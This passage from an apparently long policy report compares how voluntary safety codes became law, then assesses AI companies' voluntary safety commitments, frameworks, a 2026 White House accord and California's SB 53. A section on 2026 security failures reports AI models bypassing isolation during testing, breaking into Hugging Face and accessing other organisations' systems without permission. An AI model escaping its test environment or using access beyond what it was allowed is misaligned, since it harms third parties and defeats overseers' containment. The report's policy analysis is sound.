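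Experts from 19 countries, including the Soviet Union, worked on the second text, the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985). They suggested that neighbouring states agree in advance on whom to call, what to tell them and which events to report. An event would be reportable if radioactive material had crossed or might cross a border and could be of "radiological safety significance". The guidelines only offered terms for agreements that neighbours might wish to make, so a government without such an agreement had no obligations under them.

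The reactor at Chernobyl exploded 15 months later, early on Saturday, 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn other countries. UPI (1986) reported that on Monday morning a worker's radioactive clothes set off an alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, which evacuated 600 employees before anyone realised that the radiation came from elsewhere. According to Time's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe*, the Soviet authorities admitted that something had happened only after furious protests from Sweden and other Western countries.

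Helping to write the guidelines on notification did not persuade the Soviet government to notify anyone. The government arguably did not break them, though, because they covered neighbouring countries and Sweden had no land border with the Soviet Union.

Malone's *The Chernobyl Accident* describes how governments that had often ignored international law suddenly wanted more of it after the accident. People asked why there was no global early warning system and no global safety standards for reactors.

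Governments agreed on a warning system within months of the 1986 Chernobyl accident. On 21 May the IAEA's board decided to convene government experts, who began work in Vienna on 21 July. By 15 August, experts from 62 countries had agreed on drafts of two conventions, one on notification and one on assistance. Governments adopted both on 26 September (Watanabe, *Multilateral conventions*). The notification convention took effect on 27 October, six months after the accident, and the assistance convention followed in February 1987. Each needed the consent of only three states to enter into force, whereas the 1980 convention on nuclear material had needed 21 ratifications.

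Boyle (1999), in *Some Reflections on the Relationship of Treaties and Soft Law*, writes that the 1985 guidelines "formed the basis for the rapid adoption" of the notification convention. The two texts support this. The convention defines a reportable accident in nearly the same words, including "radiological safety significance". Its list of facts to report is also similar, covering the time and nature of the accident, the release, the weather and any protective measures. The convention extended the warning to every state the accident may physically affect, not just neighbours, but left out the guidelines' advice on joint emergency plans, shared exercises and evacuation across borders.

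### What the negotiators left voluntary

The hardest argument in Vienna was over whether states should have a duty to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. Many governments wanted one, but the United States opposed any mention of the weapons until the day before the talks ended. The compromise was an extra article under which states "may notify" other states of accidents that the convention does not cover. Even after Chernobyl, the reporting that the most powerful governments disliked stayed voluntary. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that the American, British, Chinese and Soviet experts all indicated at the final session that their governments would report such accidents anyway. Sweden accepted the compromise "only with the greatest reluctance".

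Italy complained instead that the duty applies only if a release could matter for safety in another country, and that the government responsible for the accident judges this first. This became a practical problem in 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Researchers traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large reprocessing plant. Russia denied that the plant was the source, and no government reported an accident. The amounts that reached other countries were small, so it is debatable whether the convention required a report. The convention now has 136 parties, according to the OECD NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, but we can't infer from that number how a government will behave when a report would embarrass it.

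Governments took much longer to meet the demand for global reactor standards. They adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, eight years after Chernobyl. Boyle notes that the convention put the main elements of the IAEA's voluntary safety standards into binding articles. The same accident prompted both demands, and the IAEA had voluntary texts on both subjects. The obvious difference is cost, since a telephone call is cheap, while bringing an old reactor up to a common standard may mean rebuilding it or shutting it down.

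### Ship and port security

In 1985 Palestinian gunmen hijacked an Italian cruise ship, the Achille Lauro, and killed a passenger. According to the IMO's *Frequently Asked Questions on Maritime Security*, the agency issued voluntary guidelines in 1986 on protecting passenger ships and the ports that serve them, and in 1988 governments agreed on a treaty that deals mainly with prosecuting people who attack ships. Measures to prevent attacks remained voluntary for another 16 years or so.

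In November 2001, two months after the attacks on New York and Washington, the IMO's members ordered a review of all these measures. A conference in December 2002 adopted the International Ship and Port Facility Security Code and attached it to SOLAS, the safety treaty that also makes the dangerous goods code binding. The security code took effect on 1 July 2004.

Part A of the security code, which is binding, requires ships and ports to assess the threats they face, write security plans and appoint security officers. Part B gives guidance on how to do this. The IMO left Part B advisory because it considered ships and ports too different for a single set of detailed rules.

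The IMO cannot punish anyone for breaking Part A, but a port may detain a ship that lacks a valid security certificate, expel it or refuse to let it in. A ship that has called at a badly guarded port may also face extra checks at the next one, so shipowners have a reason to avoid such ports. The IMO expected most enforcement to come from commercial pressure.

In March 2004, 15 months after the conference, the European Union made some of the advice compulsory by telling member states to follow 33 paragraphs of Part B "as if they were mandatory". These include rules on how often crews must hold security drills and the minimum contents of a security assessment. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 725/2004* (2004) explains that member states needed to make "uniform progress", and set up a procedure for making more of Part B compulsory later. According to ITIC, an insurer,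 the United States also made Part B mandatory from July 2004.

EU law also refers to the latest edition of the code, so future versions apply automatically. However, the European Parliament and Council let the European Commission begin a procedure to exclude an amendment if there is a "manifest risk" that it would lower security. The people who revise the code can therefore tighten European law more easily than they can loosen it.

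There is little evidence on whether the code has prevented attacks. The IMO noted that reports of piracy fell in early 2004, just before the deadline, but said only longer monitoring could show whether the two were connected. Piracy off Somalia rose sharply a few years later, but this is poor evidence about the code because the rise was largely due to the country having no working government.

### Different outcomes after the same attacks

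The attacks of September 2001 also made governments worry about nuclear material and radioactive sources, which voluntary texts already covered. The ship and port code became binding less than three years after the attacks, but the Amendment on nuclear material entered into force nearly 15 years after them. There is still no treaty that makes the code on radioactive sources binding.

Procedure probably explains much of the difference between the three fields, since governments were afraid of terrorists in all of them. SOLAS amendments avoid the wait for ratifications that held up the nuclear Amendment, and radioactive sources had no treaty to amend. The shipping rules were also easier to enforce, because port officials could check a ship's certificate without entering another country.

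### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Scientists can order DNA online, which speeds up research but might also help somebody obtain genetic material from a dangerous virus. In 2009 five large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and published a common screening protocol. Members promised to compare each order with a database of dangerous pathogens and to check who the customer was. They said that together they had about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

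The US Department of Health and Human Services published similar voluntary guidance in October 2010. It revised the guidance in October 2023 to cover more kinds of genetic material, shorter sequences and the makers of benchtop machines that let a laboratory produce its own DNA. Suppliers that followed the guidance had to pay for software and for biologists to examine suspicious orders, an expense their competitors could avoid by not following it.

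Voluntary screening had serious gaps. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped material that screening should have stopped. A single test can't show whether suppliers were improving, but this was a bad result 14 years after the industry had agreed on a protocol.

The US government then tried attaching a condition to research funding. In April 2024 the White House published a framework requiring federally funded scientists, starting a year later, to buy from suppliers that screened. In May 2025, just as the condition was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

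The US government took 18 months to issue its new policy on synthetic DNA, which came out on 5 November 2026. According to a Chinese news report, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from officially approved suppliers, which have to verify their customers and screen orders for sequences of 50 base pairs or more. The government will phase in the requirements over 340 days, so they should all apply by about 11 October 2027.

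Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has to do much of the work, would get enough money for it. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy, though it covers only federally funded researchers. He hopes it will push suppliers to screen all their customers, making it harder for a skilled person acting alone to get dangerous sequences. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy applies only to new benchtop machines, not to the many already in laboratories.

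Only legislation can cover the remaining customers. A 2023 bill in Congress would have required all suppliers to screen, but it did not pass. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced another in early 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that the executive branch now has a workable system and Congress already has the text it needs to extend that system. The European Commission proposed binding screening duties in its Biotech Act in December 2025. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024.

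Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American requirements could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to sell to American laboratories. Nuclear suppliers and ports have used their control over access in much the same way.

DNA screening is an imperfect example of law developing without a shock. There has been no known attack with synthetic DNA, but Hopkins lists "biosecurity-related incidents" among the reasons for political interest, along with national security concerns in both American parties. 王 connects the new policy to fears that AI will make dangerous pathogens easier to produce. Williams (2026) reported in *Tech Leaders Say AI-Created Bioweapons Are Getting Too Easy To Make* that technology leaders were publicly warning about this by June 2026. Fear of a future disaster can evidently move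 governments to act, but here they acted slowly. The condition on research grants came 17 years after the industry's protocol, and a later president could withdraw it as easily as Trump set aside the last one.

It will also be hard for outsiders to tell whether the policy works. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation. It wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. But it also wants to keep would-be attackers from learning which suppliers are careless, which is sensible but means the public may never see the results for individual companies.

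### Years from recommendation to binding rule

The time from a first recommendation to a binding rule varies greatly. The table shows the difference between the year of the recommendation and the year the rule took legal effect.

| Field | First recommendation | Binding rule | Years between | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear facilities | IAEA recommendations, 1972 | Amendment in force, 2016 | 2016 − 1972 = 44 | Attacks of September 2001, then the summits of 2010 to 2016 |
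| Dangerous goods at sea | IMDG Code, 1965 | Code mandatory, 2004 | 2004 − 1965 = 39 | No shock; most shipping nations already applied it |
| Offshore drilling | Industry standard, 1993 | US regulation, 2010 | 2010 − 1993 = 17 | Deepwater Horizon explosion |
| Connected devices | British code, 2018 | British law in force, 2024 | 2024 − 2018 = 6 | Slow voluntary uptake; the Mirai attacks came before the code |
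| Nuclear accident notification | IAEA guidelines, 1985 | Convention in force, 1986 | 1986 − 1985 = 1 | Chernobyl |

The mean of the five figures is 21.4 years. It is meaningless as a forecast because all five texts became law, and a proper average would have to include those that didn't. The code on radioactive sources, for example, has gone 23 years since its 2003 revision without becoming a treaty, and nobody knows whether or when it will.

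The figures also depend on the dates chosen. The nuclear row would show 33 years if it ended in 2005, when governments agreed on the Amendment. Supply agreements made the same recommendations binding on some countries much earlier. The sea transport row would show 48 years if it began with the UN recommendations of 1956. Two of the rows describe national rules, which one government could make alone, while the others describe treaties.

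### Four possible conditions

Four conditions might explain why some recommendations become law: a recent shock, a body able to legislate, a text precise enough to enforce, and firms that already comply and want their rivals bound too. The next table compares these conditions across eight cases, including the code on radioactive sources, which has not become a treaty.

| Case | Recent shock | Body able to legislate | Precise text | Firms wanting rivals bound |
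|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident notification | Yes | No, but three states were enough | Mostly | Not relevant |
| Ship and port security | Yes | Yes | Partly | Unclear |
| Offshore drilling | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Connected devices | Before the code | Yes | For three guidelines | Unclear |
| Dangerous goods at sea | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Nuclear facilities | Yes | Only with many ratifications | Partly | Not relevant |
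| DNA screening | No | Yes, but only used for grants | Mostly | Yes |
| Radioactive sources | Yes | Not internationally | Mostly | Unclear |

Eight cases are too few to measure the effect of each condition, especially since several of the conditions tend to occur together, but they can still show where a simple explanation fails.

**A shock** fits the cases of accident notification, ship security and offshore drilling best. Governments started work on the Chernobyl conventions and the ship security code within months of the events that prompted them. The offshore regulator had already proposed making parts of the industry's standard compulsory in 2009, but after the explosion it adopted the whole standard within six months. But a shock isn't always necessary. Dangerous goods rules became mandatory without one. Boyle gives another example, the UN Environment Programme's 1987 guidelines on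 assessing environmental impacts, which went into a European treaty in 1991 with no obvious disaster behind them. A shock isn't enough on its own, either. Three Mile Island and the Achille Lauro hijacking both led to more voluntary guidelines, and the deaths in Goiânia in 1987 did not produce a treaty on radioactive sources.

Hindsight can also exaggerate the role of shocks. Almost every dangerous industry has a serious accident over 20 or 30 years, so a historian can usually find one shortly before a new law. The IMO made the dangerous goods code mandatory in 2002, soon after the September 11 attacks, but the change was about packing and labelling and had little to do with terrorism.

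**Whether some body had the power to legislate** explains more of the difference between the cases that followed the September attacks. It also fits the case of connected devices, where Parliament could legislate once the British government decided that voluntary uptake was too slow. The Chernobyl conventions are a partial exception. The IAEA could not impose them, but governments wanted them enough to set a very low threshold for entry into force.

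Offshore drilling is a clearer exception to this condition. The regulator could have made the industry's standard compulsory at any time after 1993 but chose to wait. Congress has likewise had the power to require DNA screening since the industry published its protocol. Legal power lets officials respond quickly, but they still need a reason to use it, and that reason is often a disaster.

**Precise wording** seems to affect which parts of a code become law more than whether any do. The EU chose the frequency of drills and the minimum contents of security plans, which an inspector can check. Britain chose default passwords partly for the same reason. Governments can also make vague wording binding, as the Security Council did with export controls. The code on radioactive sources is detailed enough that the United States put parts of it into a statute, but that detail has not produced a treaty.

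A ready text probably matters most just after a shock, when governments want to act before public attention fades. After Chernobyl, experts in Vienna drafted two conventions in less than four weeks, partly because other experts had already argued over the definitions in 1983 and 1984. The guidelines had done little to prepare governments for the accident, but the quick drafting is the best evidence in these cases that the voluntary stage speeds up law.

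**Firms that want their rivals bound** by the same rules are most visible in DNA screening. Hopkins finds industry support for writing the screening requirements into law, which makes sense because suppliers that screen pay a cost that others avoid. Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture. For instance, an established supplier could press for rules that suit the screening software it already owns.

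Industry support for binding rules helps, but only weakly. The offshore rule passed although BP and others had opposed it. DNA suppliers had their own protocol in 2009, but no binding rule yet covers most of their competitors' customers. American chemical companies wanted to keep the federal security rules that bound their rivals, but the rules lapsed.

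## Whether AI companies have kept their voluntary commitments

AI companies have made several rounds of voluntary safety promises since 2023, so there is now some record of what they did afterwards. The promises matter most at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Many of them have also published safety frameworks, which describe how they will assess and limit severe risks. It is easy to establish who signed each promise, but the evidence on their conduct is much weaker because most of it comes from the companies themselves. Outsiders have no data comparable to the emissions reports that let researchers test Responsible Care.

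### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed on eight commitments with President Biden's White House. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

Two of the commitments dealt with risks from new models. Companies promised to have people inside and outside the company try to make a model do dangerous things (red-teaming), and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. Two others dealt with security. Companies promised to guard the weights of their unreleased models, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model, and to offer bounties to outsiders who found flaws. The last four were about public trust and ranged from marking AI-generated sound and images to publishing reports on what each model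 could do.

The July text covered only models more powerful overall than GPT-4 and every other model then released. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, but the White House created no way to monitor compliance. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 but left the voluntary commitments in place.

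### How sixteen companies scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. A company earned a point if its public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Two of the researchers separately assigned all 480 scores (30 for each of 16 companies) and agreed on 76 per cent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. They blamed much of the disagreement on vague wording, such as a promise to work on "protecting children".

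The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed a year after the first group. Results for individual indicators varied even more:

| Indicator | Companies meeting it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
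| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report uses for which the model is unsuitable | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with government | 2 |
| Red-team for all the risks named in the commitments | 2 |
| Give trust and safety teams real power | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies did best on commitments that took little effort or helped sell the product. All 16 described their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. All 16 also got the point for joining a forum, because they belonged to the same government-run consortium.

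Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Across the three indicators for this commitment, the 16 companies earned eight of a possible 48 points. Eleven scored zero and none got full marks. Some of the zeros are less worrying because Meta lets anyone download the weights of many of its models, and several other signatories mostly build products on models that somebody else trained. Companies also have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. But each indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could presumably have published something similar without making their weights easier to steal.

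A zero in this study can mean a company did nothing or published nothing. The scores can also be too generous, because the researchers relied on the companies' own accounts and gave credit for any constructive step. Companies that made no models for generating sound or images also got the points for marking such content automatically, which helped give that commitment the highest average, 92 per cent. Among the eight companies that made such models, the average was 84 per cent.

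The scores also do not measure whether signing changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 per cent, although both groups had had at least 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better. They scored no companies that had refused to sign, so they had no comparison group like the one King and Lenox had for the chemical industry. They recommended that companies publish a report six months after making any future commitments, partly to show what they had done because of them.

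### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Several had not signed the White House text, including Elon Musk's xAI, Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu. Four more companies joined later.

The central promise was more specific than anything in the 2023 text. Each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below them. If the company could not keep a model below the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy that model.

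By late 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories, including nearly all the leading American developers, had published a framework. This is respectable for a voluntary promise, but some were late. xAI had published only a draft by the Paris summit, and it took six months to publish the revised version it had promised within three.

Whether companies kept other promises depended on how terms were defined. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, available to the public in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google, which had called the March version experimental, replied that it was meeting them. The commitments did not define "release", and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

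SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, scored the 12 frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent. Most frameworks did not include a numerical limit on the risk the company would accept or the point at which it would pause development, although the Seoul text had asked for the latter. The scores cover only what companies wrote, and a company could behave better or worse than its framework.

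### Changes to the frameworks

A company can rewrite its framework whenever it likes, and the leading developers have done so repeatedly.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and still keep its protections stronger than the rival's. The same revision removed persuasion from the severe risks that the framework tracks. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage policies and rules for model behaviour instead.

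That September, Google DeepMind instead added harmful manipulation to its framework. This means the misuse of models persuasive enough to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes situations. The company also extended its safety reviews, which had applied before a public launch, to some large-scale internal uses of models because it thought these could be dangerous too. Within five months, two leading companies had reached opposite conclusions about whether roughly the same risk belonged in a framework.

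Anthropic made the most striking revision in February 2026. Since 2023 it had promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. The new version replaced this with a much more conditional promise to delay. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it would not help anyone for the company to stop while competitors carried on. Anthropic also argued that a company could not meet some of the old requirements without help from governments or the rest of the industry. In return, it promised regular public reports on the risks from its models, with outside review in some cases.

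The revision was therefore looser on stopping and stricter on disclosure. Kaplan's argument is reasonable up to a point, since a pause by one of several equally advanced companies may achieve little. But in signing the Seoul commitments, Anthropic had promised not to develop a model whose risks it could not control, and the new wording is hard to reconcile with that promise. OpenAI's clause about rivals raises the same difficulty, and the companies' promises commit them to little if each company's restraint depends on what the others do.

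An earlier Anthropic revision had also drawn criticism. In May 2025, the company stopped requiring its security standard for more dangerous models to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders, about a week before it first applied that standard to a model. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that no outside body could object or demand a justification. Anthropic weakened this commitment even though it was the only company that Wang and colleagues had credited with a programme against insider threats.

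### The security failures of 2026

The most serious failures of 2026 happened during testing. In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that the model responsible had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 700 AI agents had taken part. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

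Other companies had similar problems on a smaller scale. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Meta had also disclosed an incident.

It is hard to argue that any of this broke the 2023 commitments. Companies agreed to test their models for hacking ability, and OpenAI was doing so when its models got out, in one of the worst accidents the industry has had. The companies had not agreed to secure the tests themselves.

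OpenAI's handling of earlier warnings looks worse. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times investigation which found that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the attacks. The newspaper had seen company emails in which executives called for faster testing, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The 2023 commitments included a promise to give trust and safety teams real power, and OpenAI was one of the 14 companies that had not earned the point for that promise.

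### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, the day that investigation appeared, six companies signed a new voluntary agreement with President Trump. It is titled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but many reports call it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company. News reports in September called the last of these xAI, while the White House called it SpaceX in December. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had bought xAI in February. Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed in 2023 and scored fairly well, are not among the six.

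The text is very short, at one page plus signatures. Mascellino describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
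4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The first layer responds directly to the failures of the summer. The other three resemble the way banks and listed companies check their accounts. They would address cases where executives ignore their own staff, but only if the board committee is willing to overrule the executives. The companies had already adopted several of the practices, Deutscher notes, so signing required little change from them.

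Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", but it carries no penalty. When reporters asked about oversight, he said it was very hard for anyone to come in and get into such complex models, even though the accord requires outside auditors. The text states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Meta's, Mark Zuckerberg, both described the accord as a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, seemed more satisfied and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

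### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates. A few days later, Trump announced an AI task force to be led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed on a timetable, which is set out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The last column of the table below suggests what outsiders would need to see to confirm each step.

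| Deadline | Step | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's staff, budget and powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name and terms of work |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | The roadmap itself |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | The standards, if the company publishes them |
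| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have a board committee meet to review compliance | Confirmation that it met, and what it found |

The dates make the accord more precise, which was one of the improvements Wang and colleagues wanted in future commitments. But only the roadmap requires an announcement. The commitment to a board review is weaker still, because the companies only "aim" for it, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

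In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse describes the deadlines as binding but reports that nobody knows what consequences, if any, a company would face for missing one. None of the deadlines had passed by early December, so it was too early to judge whether companies had complied.

It will be easy to count how many AI companies hire auditors, but the count could be misleading, as outside certification was under Responsible Care. Auditors could do better if they test a company's controls directly, for example by trying to get a model out of its test environment, instead of checking that the company has written procedures.

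In the same week, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies signed the Dumfries House Principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit organisation, drafted them after King Charles III invited people from the industry to a meeting in Scotland. The ten principles call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and remains under human control. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles are binding. They are so broad that it would be difficult to show that a company had broken one, and they add little to the record of whether companies keep their commitments.

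### Government testing and outside evaluators

Some outsiders now see much more than the public does. Trump's June 2026 executive order set up voluntary government testing of models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed in 2024 to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly, and they were the only companies that got the point for sharing information with government.

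Under a voluntary arrangement, Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models from several leading companies before release and published some of its findings. But Rost notes that the institute cannot demand access, require changes or block a release. If a company refuses to provide a model, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. A list of models that a government has tested is therefore useful only alongside a list of those it asked to test but could not.

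Two companies have gone further and let evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

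OpenAI followed in November, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

These arrangements are the biggest improvement in the evidence since 2023. An evaluator who can talk to staff and examine internal systems can find out whether a company follows its framework, which Wang and colleagues could not do from public documents. The restrictions seem tolerable if companies use them only to protect trade secrets and security details. A delay could do more damage than a redaction, because a warning is much less useful after the model has been released.

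The comparison with bank examiners also makes the arrangement look better than it is. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can fine a bank or restrict its business, and the bank can't ask them to leave. METR has no such powers and needs the company's consent for access. It may hesitate to publish something that would end that access, although its blunt account of the Hugging Face attack suggests that it doesn't hesitate much.

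Anthropic and OpenAI may be able to meet the accord's third requirement largely with evaluators they already have, since the text allows an "auditor or evaluator". Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX will probably have to do more to meet the deadline.

### Failing grades and the case for self-regulation

Rost gives the harshest overall assessment of the voluntary system. His paper, published in April 2026, compares six ways of overseeing AI, including the EU's AI Act and the American regulation of medical devices, on six criteria from political theory. One of them is a model for AI based on the IAEA's nuclear inspections. Each criterion has four possible ratings: strong, adequate, strained and failing. The frontier developers' voluntary commitments came last:

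| Criterion | What it requires | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Public reasons that the people affected could accept | Failing |
| Accountability | Disclosure, a body that can demand answers, and consequences | Failing |
| Non-domination | A real chance for affected people to contest decisions | Failing |
| Institutional resilience | Backups if one safeguard breaks down | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Outside power to correct or stop a system | Strained |
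| Subsidiarity | Decisions at the appropriate level of government | Strained |

Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one person's judgement and that the poor results may reflect weak institutions more than the difficulty of overseeing very capable models. Some of the criteria are almost impossible for a voluntary system to meet. For example, a company has no democratic authority for safety rules it writes itself, however good they are, so a failing grade for legitimacy is weak evidence about how the company behaves.

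The accountability rating is more informative because it rests on facts that can change. Rost wrote that the companies' own reports were the only accountability mechanism, with no outside verification. That is no longer true of Anthropic and OpenAI. If the new evaluators publish freely, those two companies will do much better on the first part of his test, disclosure. Little has changed on the other two parts, since no outside body can use the accord to make a company justify itself or face consequences. California's SB 53 requires some incident reports, but that legal duty did not come from the accord.

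The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, takes a more favourable view. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but accepts that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Wang and colleagues have criticisms, but they also list some advantages of voluntary measures in general. Companies can try different ways of meeting a commitment, they can aim for something more useful than avoiding legal trouble, and the same measures can work across countries with different legal systems.

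The history of the frameworks offers some support for this. Google added manipulation to its framework without waiting for a statute to define it, and Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated different terms for their evaluators, so other companies will be able to see which terms work better. A law written in 2023 might have focused on released models and missed the danger of testing models, as the commitments did.

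But experimentation helps only if somebody compares the results and the companies adopt what worked. The six companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they would be judging their own work. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, goes further. He thinks only legal liability, regulation and an end to the companies' race can reduce the risks.

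The record so far fits the Atlantic Council's position better than Londono's. The companies have done a fair amount that no law required, especially on testing and disclosure. They have been least reliable on the promises that would set them back most, such as stopping development when they can't control a risk. Two of the leading developers have rewritten that promise so that it depends on what their rivals do.

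## How AI commitments have entered statutes and lawsuits

California was the first American state to give AI companies' safety promises legal force. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, which most had already promised to do, and then to follow it. It contains few safety measures of its own. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into something the state can monitor and enforce.

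New York has since passed a similar law, while the European Union tied a voluntary code to legal duties it had already enacted. California has also sued OpenAI, but under much older statutes.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The San Francisco Public Press counted five when the governor signed the law: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

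According to an analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the final bill requires a large developer's framework to explain how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages risks from its internal use of models. The duties concern catastrophic risks, in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

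The company must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using its models internally. It has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about whether it follows its framework, but statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

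Under SB 53, companies still write the content of their own frameworks. According to the committee, the law prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company can set its danger threshold very high without breaking the law, as long as it publishes the threshold and sticks to it. It can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 allows changes like Anthropic's revision of February 2026, which made its promise to stop training much more conditional.

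Companies now have one more reason to write vaguely, because breaking a precise promise can lead to a fine. Brookings asks whether the companies' reports will gradually become boilerplate, and the law does little to prevent this.

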